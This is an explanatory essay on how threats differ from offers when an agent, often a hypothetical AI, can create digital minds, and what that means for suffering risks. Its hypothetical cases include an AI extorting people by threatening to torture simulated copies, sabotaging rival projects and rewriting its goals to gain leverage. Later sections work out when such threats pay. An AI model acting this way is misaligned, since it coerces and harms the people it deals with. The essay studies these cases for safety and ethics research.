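# Threats and offers involving digital minds: why they differ, and what follows for suffering risks

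## Digital minds, suffering risks and the terms of bargaining

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It may be a copy of a human mind or a new design, and whether any exist today depends on what counts as a mind. An agent that could create digital minds and control their lives would have an unusual way to influence others. It could offer good lives, such as a very long life on a computer for anyone who helps it. It could also threaten to create suffering minds unless others give in.

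Threats involving digital minds attract most of the interest in this subject because an agent that carried them out on a large scale could cause more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Threats and offers differ in what they require the agent making them to give up, what makes them believable and what happens when they fail.

### Minds on computers

An upload is a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular person's brain. Neuroscientists call the method whole brain emulation, and they distinguish it from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by any means. An emulation does so through the same internal causes, reproduced down to a chosen level of biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model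 could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Someone weighing an offer of life as an upload would care a lot about this difference, because a convincing imitation would not benefit them.

To make an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of the living brain. They would then preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, a step that destroys it. Finally, they would photograph the slices under an electron microscope, map every neuron and connection, and build a running model from the map and the recordings.

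Brain emulation research has so far reached the scale of insects. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest whole-brain wiring map to date, which covers a fruit fly's 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. In March 2026 Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain steering a virtual body, but the model largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, according to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece mapped at the level of single connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, 2025). The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation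 a few decades away. Automation could shorten that time. It has already helped cut the cost of mapping one neuron from about $16,500 to roughly $100.

Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a copy is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The virtual body walked very much like a real fly, although no fly brain was involved. A person who watched an alleged upload of a friend chat and laugh would face the same difficulty, on a larger scale, in judging whether the copy was faithful.

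Newly designed digital minds need no brain scan, so they could arrive long before uploads. Unlike biological minds, both kinds could be copied and sped up. Once one such mind exists, a second needs only the hardware and electricity to run it. A mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a century, happy or miserable, in about five weeks. Present hardware is nowhere near fast enough to do this for a mind of human size. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum, with some 68 billion simplified neurons, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled.

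### Two disputed assumptions

All of this matters morally only if digital minds can feel, and philosophers disagree about that. Functionalists hold that pain is whatever plays a certain causal role in a mind, so a good enough emulation of a person in pain is in pain. Their opponents hold that consciousness depends on living tissue or on the physical make-up of the hardware, so simulating pain does not by itself produce it. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, says only that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, depending on how they are built, and calls even this controversial. Newly designed minds need a different argument. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, points out that pain evolved as a learning signal, which suggests that learning may go faster with negative signals, and that one might count a sufficiently complex artificial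 learner as capable of suffering. That seems a weaker case than the one for emulations, which would at least share the structure of a brain that does feel.

A second dispute is about whether a copy of a person is that person. If people continue wherever their memories, character and intentions continue, an upload could be the person whose brain was scanned. If a person is a living organism, the person dies with the organism and the upload is somebody else. Copying is a particular problem for the first, psychological view, because two uploads from one scan have an equal claim to be the original, yet they are two people and the original was one. Some philosophers conclude that identity is not what matters, and that it is enough if someone with the right memories and concerns lives on, but others find little comfort in that.

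The disputes over whether an upload would feel and whether it would be the same person matter more for offers than for threats. A selfish person has no reason to accept a life as an upload unless the upload would feel and would be them, or close enough to them to care about. A threat to torture copies can work even if a copy is only a stranger with the target's memories, because a kind target will still want to prevent the torture, though a selfish one can ignore it. People respond to threats and offers based on their beliefs about digital minds, but the amount of suffering depends on what those minds are actually like. A threat could therefore work on someone even if no digital mind could ever feel anything.

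### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed. Baumann sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude more suffering than the world contains now. Even factory farming does not meet that threshold, although DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020.

In a review of Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst*, Mat Rozas (2023) finds this too restrictive and also objects to counting total suffering. Suppose people settle the universe in vast numbers and live wonderful lives, apart from a few minutes of slight discomfort each. The total discomfort would be astronomical, so Rozas argues that the definition makes this happy future a grave s-risk. The objection succeeds against the definition as literally worded, but it has little force against DiGiovanni's wording, which requires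 the suffering to be intense and involuntary. Threats of torture would easily meet that condition.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- **Incidental:** the suffering is a side effect of something else. A civilisation might run on the labour of digital workers who suffer, because nobody bothered to design them otherwise.
- **Natural:** no powerful agent is involved, as when wild animals suffer on a great many planets.
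- **Agential:** an agent brings the suffering about on purpose.

Sadism, hatred and the wish to punish are the obvious motives for agential risks, but an agent can also cause suffering deliberately without wanting it for its own sake. DiGiovanni notes that AIs which fail to reach a compromise may do harm as a tactic even if none of them values harm. Baumann mentions an escalating war in which the sides threaten worst-case outcomes to make each other yield. Threats therefore count as agential risks, though a single episode can involve both agential and incidental suffering. If an AI simulated people in detail to find out whether they would give in, and the simulated people suffered, their suffering would be incidental.

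80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, thinks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing suffering risks (s-risks). The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, concentrates on worst-case risks from advanced AI, including what happens when AI systems bargain and fail to agree. Estimates of the danger are guesses. Rozas reports that Baumann, one of the main writers on the subject, puts the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or more, which is compatible with 80,000 Hours' view that they are much less likely than human extinction.

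Some people in this field hold a suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. One can care about s-risks without sharing this view. DiGiovanni argues that moral views differ far more on what is good than on whether severe suffering is bad, so someone unsure which view is correct has reason to guard against severe suffering. Giving s-risks top priority requires further argument, because a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering on one scale, may prefer to work on preventing extinction if s-risks are improbable enough.

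### Commitment and credibility

The terms of bargaining are easier to learn from a family example than from one about AI. A mother tells her teenage son that she will cancel the summer holiday if he comes home after eleven tonight. The son is the *target*, whose behaviour she wants to change. Cancelling the holiday would be the *execution* of the threat. It would also hurt his little sister, who has done nothing wrong, and the mother, who was looking forward to the beach.

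The threat has *credibility* to the extent that the son expects her to go through with it. He has reason to doubt that she will, because once he is late, cancelling the holiday cannot change that. She could make the threat more credible with a *commitment*, a step that binds her later conduct. For instance, she could give the tickets to an aunt with instructions to sell them at one minute past eleven unless he rings from the house.

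Offers need credibility too. If she offers to pay for driving lessons if he comes home on time every evening for a month, he may wonder whether she will still pay when the month is over. She can reassure him by paying the driving school in advance.

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in introducing its work on AI bargaining that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. One possible reason is that a program could let the other side read its code, while the mother has nothing comparable to show.

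Without an aunt to hold the tickets, what the mother does at half past eleven depends on how she makes decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent picks the act with the best expected effects from now on. If cancelling does nothing for future evenings, she keeps the holiday, and a son who knows this stays out. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned its situation. Suppose a punctual evening is worth 3 to her and losing the holiday is worth −10. Her son is punctual 95 per cent of the time if he expects her to carry out the threat, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. A policy of cancelling when he is late is then worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35 per evening, against 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 for a policy of letting it go. The updateless mother therefore cancels, even though doing so only makes her worse off on this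 particular night. If the threat made him punctual only 70 per cent of the time, the policy of cancelling would be worth −0.9 and she would drop it.

The policy of cancelling works because the son predicts it. He can learn his mother's habits by watching her, but an agent could also predict another without any contact between them, purely by knowing how the other reasons. Influence through such predictions, rather than through cause and effect, is called *acausal*. Baumann mentions in a footnote that on some decision theories this influence could extend even to regions of the universe that no signal from here can reach.

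### Two running cases

Suppose an AI needs the help of people it cannot force. They might control the computers it runs on, or the permission to build more.

In the *upload offer*, the AI promises whoever helps a long and happy life as an upload once it can provide one. To keep that promise, it would have to scan the helpers' brains well enough for the uploads to count as those people, and then keep the uploads running for as long as it promised.

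In the *threat of simulated punishment*, the AI wants the same help from the same people, and threatens to create copies of anyone who resists and make the copies suffer. The copies might be rough, pieced together from letters and recordings, but they would still be cause for alarm if they could feel. Roko's basilisk is a well-known related thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help bring it about.

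In both cases, the people have to decide first. The AI acts later, perhaps years later, and by then it has either received their help or had to manage without it.

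## How a threat differs from an offer

In both the upload offer and the threat of simulated punishment, people who help the AI end up better off than people who refuse. That difference gives them a reason to help, and it could be equally large in both cases. To distinguish the threat from the offer, the outcomes of helping and refusing must be compared with the default outcome, which is what would have happened if the AI had made no proposal.

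Let *C* be how well things go if the target complies, *R* how well they go if the target refuses, and *D* how well they go by default. All three are measured by the target's own values, so they include the fate of anyone the target cares about. A proposal gives the target a reason to comply only if *C* is higher than *R*. It is an offer if refusing leaves the target no worse off than the default (*C* > *R* ≥ *D*), and a threat if refusing leaves the target worse off than the default (*R* < *D*). The mother who would cancel a booked holiday is making a threat, because the family was going on holiday anyway. When she proposes to pay for driving lessons, she is making an offer, because her son wouldn't have had the lessons by default.

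Some proposals, which philosophers call throffers, combine a threat with an offer. For example, an AI might upload everyone who helps and torture copies of everyone who does not, so that *C* > *D* > *R*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* counts throffers as threats because its test compares the default with the outcome the target likes less. A passer-by who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm, so a robber who would hurt her for keeping it is threatening her. A customer who does not pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so a travel agent selling one is only making an offer. The wording of a proposal does not settle whether it is a threat, because a robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life".

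Much of the philosophical literature is about coercion, which requires more than a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, imagines someone who demands money and threatens to tie the victim's shoelaces together. This is a threat, but a victim who paid could hardly claim that he had no choice. The part of the literature relevant here deals with the default outcome, which philosophers usually call the baseline.

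### Nozick's baseline and its rivals

Most of the modern discussion starts from Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" has two meanings. We can expect a man to be late because he always is, or expect him to be on time because he ought to be. Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baseline in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coercion*. The two usually match. When a robber threatens to shoot someone, for example, the victim would not normally be shot and also ought not to be.

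In Nozick's best-known example, the baselines give different results. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no particular reason. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since a slave who refuses only gets his usual beating. But it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him or own him.

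Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave prefers a world without beatings, so he faces a threat. Nozick also discussed a drug dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 and now demands an unpleasant errand as well. The addict prefers the usual course of events to the morally required one, in which presumably nobody sells him drugs, so he faces a threat too.

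This rule gives the right answer about the slave, but Michael Gorr asked why the target's preferences should matter only when the two baselines disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that if those preferences always mattered, a power company that cuts off customers who do not pay would be coercing them, because they would rather have free electricity. The statistical baseline also has problems. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick, describes a shop that charges the same price for bread all year and then raises it sharply. Its customers do worse than they had come to expect, but the shop has only made them a poorer offer.

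Harry Frankfurt raised the same difficulty about prices in 1973. According to the same course's handout on his work, also titled *Coercion* (2026), he proposed asking what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the shop, nobody could buy its bread at any price, so even a high price is an offer. Frankfurt made an exception for proposers who have the target in their power. Withholding a benefit can be a threat if the target cannot readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair price, such as having to commit a crime in exchange for a life-saving drug. The exception could easily cover an AI that controls the target's only way to survive. It also makes the distinction depend on moral judgment again, since somebody has to decide which prices are unfair.

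In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer used an openly moral test, by which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be. This often means that the proposer would be violating the target's rights. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), from the same course, applies his ideas to a passer-by who will save a drowning swimmer for $10,000. By the statistical test this is an offer, because the swimmer would otherwise drown, but by the moral test it is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to save him. Wertheimer also considered a third test, how the proposal feels to its recipient. He did not think one baseline was right for every purpose, although judging whether a proposal is wrongful seems to require the moral one.

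Zimmerman objected to settling whether a proposal is wrong before deciding whether it is coercive. People argue about whether low wages are coercive because they hope the answer will help show whether the wages are wrong. If they must first decide whether the wages are wrong, calling them coercive adds nothing. He therefore kept the statistical baseline but also asked whether the proposer is actively keeping the target out of a better position. In his main example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach of a remote island and offers him a miserable job there. The island's only other factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, gets to the beach first and offers an equally miserable job. Zimmerman says that both exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

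I find this hard to resist as an account of what is different about the kidnapper.

Objecting that a bargain is harsh is different from objecting that the proposer arranged for it to be harsh. An AI that sold uploads could face either objection.

### Extortion and bargaining

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which focuses on powerful future agents, also defines trade and extortion relative to a default. In positive-sum trade, agents change their behavior in a way that leaves both better off than the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make another worse off than the default unless the other gives it something, such as money or time. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the extortionist too, or at least does not help. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it is a response to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other side.

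Baumann admits that the "default option" is vague. He suggests it could be defined as what you would have done if you were just maximising your own utility. Taken literally, this definition fails because a successful extortionist maximises its own utility by extorting. The definition needs to exclude whatever the agent hopes to gain by pressuring others.

The default matters because extortion and ordinary bargaining look the same without it. In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. In a comparable sale, Alice asks $1,000 for an old machine that would be worth $10,000 to Bob. If he does not buy it, she will have to pay $500 to get rid of it. The table shows each person's gain or loss compared with what would have happened if Alice had never contacted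 Bob.

| | Bob pays $1,000 | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |
| Machine | Alice +$1,500, Bob +$9,000 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

In both rows, Alice is $1,500 better off if Bob pays than if he refuses, and Bob is $9,000 better off. They could haggle over the price of the machine just as they could over the price of leaving the button alone, and both would prefer any payment below $10,000 to no deal. This is what Baumann means when he writes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade.

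The two rows differ in where they start. Bob is glad that Alice called about the machine, but he would much rather she had never called about the button. The sale also creates $10,500 of value. With the button, at best $1,000 changes hands, and at worst the two of them lose $10,500 between them.

The other difference is that buying the machine encourages more people to offer Bob things for sale, while paying Alice to leave the button alone encourages more people to threaten him. Giving in to a demand for $1,000 can therefore cost much more than $1,000, and Baumann suggests this may be why so many people feel strongly that one should never give in.

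### Some hard cases

Suppose an AI offers to create a million happy people if a philanthropist helps it. This is an offer because those people would never exist without the proposal, so refusing leaves her where she was. Philosophers disagree about whether creating someone benefits that person, but the classification does not depend on the answer, because the proposal is aimed at the philanthropist. If she does not care about adding happy people, the proposal is still an offer, but it does not tempt her. With someone who thought it wrong to create any new people, however, the AI could make a threat by saying it would create the same million happy people unless he helped.

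Suppose an AI creates suffering copies of people and then sells their release. It would clearly be wrong to call this an offer, but that is the result if the baseline is the situation when the AI names its price, because the copies are already suffering by then and a target who refuses gets no more than the status quo. Zimmerman describes two cases with the same structure. In one, a man throws someone into the water and then asks for the victim's life savings in return for a rescue. In the other, a dictator takes away all civil rights and returns them one at a time to people who do as he wants. Zimmerman calls these coercive offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be mostly a dispute about words, since the coercion seems to lie in what the proposer did beforehand. It is simpler to treat creating the copies and selling their release as one plan. The target is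 worse off than if the AI had no such plan, so this is a threat, and the AI has carried out part of it in advance.

The judgment changes if the AI had another reason to create the copies. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with a serious crime and then offer a deal. The first has a strong case and would have brought the charge anyway, while the second has a weak case and brings it only to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, although the suspect might not be able to tell which kind of prosecutor is making the offer.

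An AI that "promises" to refrain from a harm it would have profited from is like the prosecutor with the strong case. For example, it might run a profitable business on suffering digital workers and propose to close it if people help the AI. The suffering would have continued anyway, so refusing leaves the targets at the default, and the AI is making an offer. Nozick drew a related line between threats and warnings, using an employer who says he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to influence the vote, and giving a warning if closing really would suit him better and he only wants the workers to know. The *Coercion* handout treats the mixed case, in which the employer really would close but announces it to scare the workers, as disputed.

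On the moral baseline, the AI with the cruel business is making a threat, because it should not be running such a business at all. The two differences between Alice's button and her machine also conflict here. The targets are glad that the AI approached them, since otherwise the suffering would have continued, so in dealings with this AI alone, it is an offer. But if they pay, others learn that it is worth starting a cruel business in the hope that somebody will pay to close it, which is the same bad effect that giving in to a threat has on other agents.

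Most people approve of some threats, such as laws that punish people for failing to rescue others. Under such a law, a selfish man who would otherwise walk past a drowning child faces prison if he does, so the state is threatening him. Baumann agrees that this is technically extortion if a pure egoist would not help by default. He adds that these laws benefit the average person, who therefore has reason to support them, and that one could even see them as a kind of trade. On Wertheimer's baseline, the state may not be threatening the man at all, because a fair punishment does not leave him worse off than he ought to be. It seems better to call the law a justified threat. Otherwise we would have to agree on whether each law is just before we could say how it changes people's behaviour. Kiener reports that critics of moral definitions make a similar point about a police officer who shouts "drop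 the gun or I will shoot".

The same case shows a weakness in the definition of retaliation, which depends on someone's judgement of what is uncooperative. An AI could claim that people who did not help it had failed to rescue everyone it might have saved, and describe the torture of their copies as retaliation. Rescue laws are a poor comparison because ordinary people have reason to want them, since anyone might need rescue, and because they punish the person who failed to help rather than a copy of that person.

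### How the upload offer can become a threat

The remaining case is an AI that will upload only its supporters and let everyone else die. Suppose someone values the rest of an ordinary life at 40 and a long life as an upload at 1,000. A supporter gets 1,000. Someone who refuses gets 40, or only 1 if the AI has already released a fatal disease. Whether the AI is making an offer or a threat depends on the default.

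| Default outcome | *D* | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no AI, and people die at the usual age | 40 | 40 | Offer |
| The AI was going to upload everyone until it saw that it could ask for something in return | 1,000 | 40 | Threat |
| The AI uploads everyone, because it has a duty to | 1,000 | 40 | Threat |
| The AI has released a disease, and the default is life with the disease | 1 | 1 | Offer |
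| The AI has released a disease, and the default is life without it | 40 | 1 | Threat |

In the ordinary version, where people are dying of old age and the AI would not otherwise have uploaded them, the AI is making an offer. The offer may still be shameful. If the AI could easily upload everyone, it resembles the passer-by who wants $10,000 to save a swimmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* leave open whether refusing an easy rescue violates anyone's rights. If it does not, on Wertheimer's view someone could demand an exorbitant price for the rescue without making a threat.

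The pressure on a dying person would also be enormous. Joel Feinberg thought such pressure could make an offer coercive. His example was a rich man who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. An AI with the only cure for death would be in a similar position. But an offer can be almost impossible to refuse and still leave those who refuse it no worse off than before.

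Whether the AI's proposal is a threat can depend on whether the AI created its monopoly on uploading. Zimmerman discusses someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an outrageous price. He is inclined to call this coercion, but not if an accident had destroyed the other supplies. By the same reasoning, an AI that had sabotaged every other uploading project would be threatening people with a death that those projects might have prevented.

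### Which baselines resist manipulation

The last two rows of the table describe the same disease and the same proposal, so an AI that could choose the baseline could choose whether the proposal counts as a threat or an offer. If the default is whatever usually happens, an agent can change it by forming a habit, as the slave owner did. An AI that tortured copies every night for a year would make torture normal, and could then present a night without torture as an offer. If the default is the situation at the moment of the proposal, the agent only has to do the damage before proposing. If the baseline depends on how the proposal feels, the agent can change it through wording, such as by calling the absence of torture a bonus for helpers. Nozick's rule about the target's preferences is harder for a proposer to exploit, but it gives targets a reason to misstate what they want.

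The moral baseline works much better, because beating a slave every day does not make the beatings more acceptable, and releasing a disease does not give an AI the right to sell the cure. It also helps with two cases that Zimmerman was unsure about. In one, a man steals a woman's car and will return it only if she does a chore for him. In the other, she had stolen the car from him, and he takes it back before making the same proposal. In both cases he has removed her from a position she preferred, and only the moral baseline clearly separates them. Its weakness is that the parties have to agree on what they owe each other, and an AI and the people it wants to influence might not.

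Frankfurt's baseline resists manipulation only if one removes the right things from it. Removing only the proposal still leaves the kidnapped man on the beach, but removing the proposer from history altogether goes too far. Suppose an AI uploaded someone years ago who would otherwise be dead by now. The AI could then threaten to delete him, and deletion would leave him no worse off than the baseline.

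A better baseline is what the proposer would have done if it had known it could gain nothing by influencing anyone. This repairs Baumann's suggested definition. The new baseline excludes the kidnapping, the disease and the copies that the AI created to sell their release. It includes the charge that the honest prosecutor would have brought anyway and the cruel business that was making money.

This baseline should also include whatever the proposer has promised in return for something it has already received. Suppose the AI uploads a helper as agreed, and later says that it will switch him off unless he does more work. Without any hope of further work, it might already have switched him off to save electricity, so by the original baseline it is offering him more life. But the AI promised him a long life in return for help he has already given. When the baseline includes that promise, the AI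 is making a threat.

The main difficulty is finding out what an agent would have done if it had nothing to gain from influencing its targets. An AI could claim that it was going to run the suffering copies anyway, for research, and its targets might be unable to check. That is a problem for anyone who plans to accept offers and refuse threats. An AI could even rewrite its own goals so that it enjoyed the copies' suffering, and then say truthfully that it would torture them whether or not anyone paid. If it changed its goals to gain leverage, the torture is still a threat, because without that motive it would not have changed its goals or tortured the copies. If it came to enjoy the suffering by accident, it would have tortured them anyway, so paying it to stop would be accepting an offer.

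## When threats and promises have to be paid for

An AI that enjoyed its copies' suffering would lose nothing by torturing them, but most agents lose something when they carry out a threat. Keeping a promise can also involve a loss. A mother who pays for the driving lessons she promised is worse off, as is one who gives up her holiday to carry out a threat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats both threats and promises as involving a loss for whoever makes them, and says this is why both are hard to believe.

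Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that someone who makes a promise has to give something up when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat has to do so when it fails. If the son comes home on time for a month, his mother has to pay for the lessons. If he comes home by eleven because he is afraid of losing the holiday, she gives up nothing and the family goes to the beach.

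### A worked example

Suppose B owns a violin worth 400 to him and 1,000 to A. A can offer him 600 for it, or she can threaten to do him 10,000 worth of damage unless he hands it over. Carrying out the threat would cost her 500. Assume she keeps her word in both cases, leaving aside whether a rational agent would carry out a threat that has already failed. The table shows gains and losses compared with the default outcome, in which A never approaches B.

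| | B complies | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A offers 600 | A +400, B +200 (together +600) | A 0, B 0 (together 0) |
| A threatens harm | A +1,000, B −400 (together +600) | A −500, B −10,000 (together −10,500) |

If B complies, the joint gain is 600 either way, because the violin passes from someone who values it at 400 to someone who values it at 1,000. The payment only determines how they split that gain. With the offer, they both get some of it, while with the threat, A gets all of it plus the 400 that B loses. If B refuses the offer, he keeps his violin and she keeps her money. If he refuses the threat and she carries it out, he still has the violin, but together they lose 10,500. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines a threat as extortion only if carrying it out leaves both sides worse off than the default.

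The two successes look equally good only because A values the violin more than B does. Suppose instead that it belonged to B's grandfather, and is worth 1,000 to B and 400 to A. No price would suit them both, so an offer would fail. The threat could still work, and then A would gain 400 while B lost 1,000. In *Carrots versus sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009) state that enforcing a demand by rewards is always efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, while enforcing it by punishments can reduce total value. For an exchange like this one, the claim about rewards holds only if nobody else is affected. If B is a guard and A is buying the key to a cell, their bargain may harm other people.

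### When the threat pays

If B gives in with probability *p*, the threat is worth 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) to A, which is positive only if *p* is above 1/3. In general, if a threatener gains *g* when a threat works and loses *c* when they have to carry it out, the threat is worth making if *p* is above *c*/(*g* + *c*). The formula leaves out the harm to B because a threatener who doesn't care about the target has no reason to count it, except for its effect on *p*.

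Even if the threat is better for A than doing nothing, the offer may be better still. If she is sure that B would accept 600, the offer is worth 400 to her, and the threat is worth more only if the chance that he gives in is above 60 per cent. If he is equally likely to accept the offer or give in to the threat, the threat is better for her when that chance is above about 45 per cent.

So threats suit cases where most people comply. Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, used this to explain why governments enforce laws with punishments. When most people obey, punishing the few who don't costs far less than rewarding everyone who does. Suppose A approaches a hundred violin owners. If 90 comply, carrying out her threats against the other 10 costs her 5,000, whereas buying the 90 violins would cost 54,000. If only 20 comply, the threats cost 40,000 and the purchases 12,000. Baldwin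 concluded that, other things being equal, promises should be more useful between hostile states or among criminals than in a well-ordered country, though he knew that most people assumed the opposite.

Slantchev also considers paying an enemy every year not to attack. The payments would never end, and they might strengthen the enemy enough to make an attack more tempting. By contrast, a threat to retaliate can stand for decades without anyone carrying it out, though the army behind it still needs paying.

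A  punishment that hasn't been carried out can be used again to threaten the next target. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) contrasts this with rewards, which are used up each time somebody complies. If A threatens ten violin owners in turn and they all give in, she gets ten violins without spending anything, whereas buying them would have cost her 6,000.

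### Why threats tend to grow

Half of the targets in the worked example might refuse, because they may doubt that A will carry out the threat. The violin is worth 400 to B, and the threatened harm is 10,000. If B simply weighs expected losses, he should refuse whenever he thinks the chance that A will follow through is below 4 per cent, since 4 per cent of 10,000 is 400.

Suppose A threatens ten times the harm, at ten times the cost to herself. B should refuse only if he puts the chance that she will carry out the threat below 0.4 per cent, and fewer people will be that sceptical. Say compliance rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

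| Threatened harm | Cost to A of execution | Chance that B complies | A's expected gain | B's expected harm from execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 400 | 10,000 |

A does better with the larger threat, but B's expected harm doubles, because the threat is carried out one-fifth as often and does ten times as much harm when it is. So we can't judge how dangerous threats are just by how seldom people carry them out.

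Baldwin described the same tendency without numbers. He argued that a bigger threat is more likely to succeed, so the threatener is less likely to have to carry it out. He concluded that big threats are cheap to make, but here A's expected cost of execution rises from 250 to 500, and she comes out ahead only because she gets the violin more often. Baldwin's argument also assumes that a threat's size has no effect on its credibility, as he says in a footnote. That is doubtful when A would have to spend 5,000 to punish someone for keeping a violin worth 1,000 to her. Schelling thought that a threat could be too large to work only if its size made people stop believing it.

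A needs a compliance rate above 83 per cent to gain anything from the larger threat, and above 87.5 per cent to gain more than she did from the smaller one. A threat to do a million in harm at a cost of 50,000 would have to work more than 98.8 per cent of the time to be worth more than 400. If A's costs rise in proportion to the harm, she soon has nothing to gain from making a larger threat. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann also doubts that extortionists would choose arbitrarily large threats, and he asks for a better formal account.

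But costs need not rise in proportion to harm. If A could do 100,000 worth of damage for the same 500, the larger threat would be worth 850 to her, and she would have little reason not to threaten even more. The cost to the threatener of each additional unit of suffering is therefore crucial for threats that involve digital minds.

It also matters why people refuse. Some owners may have sold the violin already, or never received the message, and no threat will move them. Schelling modelled this with a fixed probability that the threat fails, whatever its size. Suppose one owner in ten cannot comply, and the other nine believe A completely. If she threatens certain punishment, her expected gain is 850 and the expected harm per owner is 1,000. She could instead threaten a 5 per cent chance of punishment, for example by rolling a twenty-sided die in front of a witness. That is still enough to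 persuade anyone who would lose only 400 by complying. Her expected gain rises to 897.50 and the expected harm falls to 50. In Schelling's model, the threatener should use the smallest chance of punishment that still works. Making the punishment itself smaller has much the same effect as making it less likely.

In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci found the corresponding problem in law. Punishments work best when everyone can comply about equally easily and the lawmaker knows it. When she doesn't know what she can ask of each person, she ends up punishing people who were unable to obey. An offer hurts nobody if the person can't accept it, for example because he has already sold the violin someone wants to buy.

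So A has a reason to enlarge the threat if people refuse because they doubt her, and to shrink it if they refuse because they can't comply. She may not know why they are refusing. Baldwin expected uncertain threateners to make their threats too big rather than too small, because too big a threat is usually just superfluous. Schelling's example was a man who threatens to blow up himself and his opponent when threatening tear gas would have been enough. If the opponent complies, the man loses nothing by having exaggerated.

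Exaggerated promises cost something. If A offers 900 to someone who would have taken 600, she wastes 300. She may still gain by raising an offer that people often reject. If going from 600 to 700 raised the chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.9, her expected gain would rise from 200 to 270. But B's expected gain would also rise, from 100 to 270, and A will never offer more than the 1,000 that the violin is worth to her. Threats have no comparable limit. A was prepared to spend 5,000 on punishing B, which is five times the value of the violin.

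### Baumann's conditions for extortion

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three ratios as rules of thumb for judging whether extortion is likely to work.

The first, *r*₁, is the threatener's gain from success divided by the cost of carrying out the threat. For A it is 1,000/500 = 2. The second, *r*₂, is the target's loss from giving in divided by the additional loss he would suffer if he refused and the threatener went ahead. For B it is 400/9,600, or about 0.04. The third, *t*, is the harm to the target from the threat being carried out divided by the cost to the threatener, which here is 10,000/500 = 20. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if all three ratios are favourable, with *r*₁ above 1, *r*₂ below 1 and *t* above 1.

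The first two conditions can be stated in terms of probabilities. If *r*₁ is above 1, the threat can be worth making even when fewer than half of the targets comply. If *r*₂ is below 1, it can make sense for the target to give in even when he thinks the threat probably won't be carried out. One half is an arbitrary threshold, but an extortionist would sensibly want both conditions to hold.

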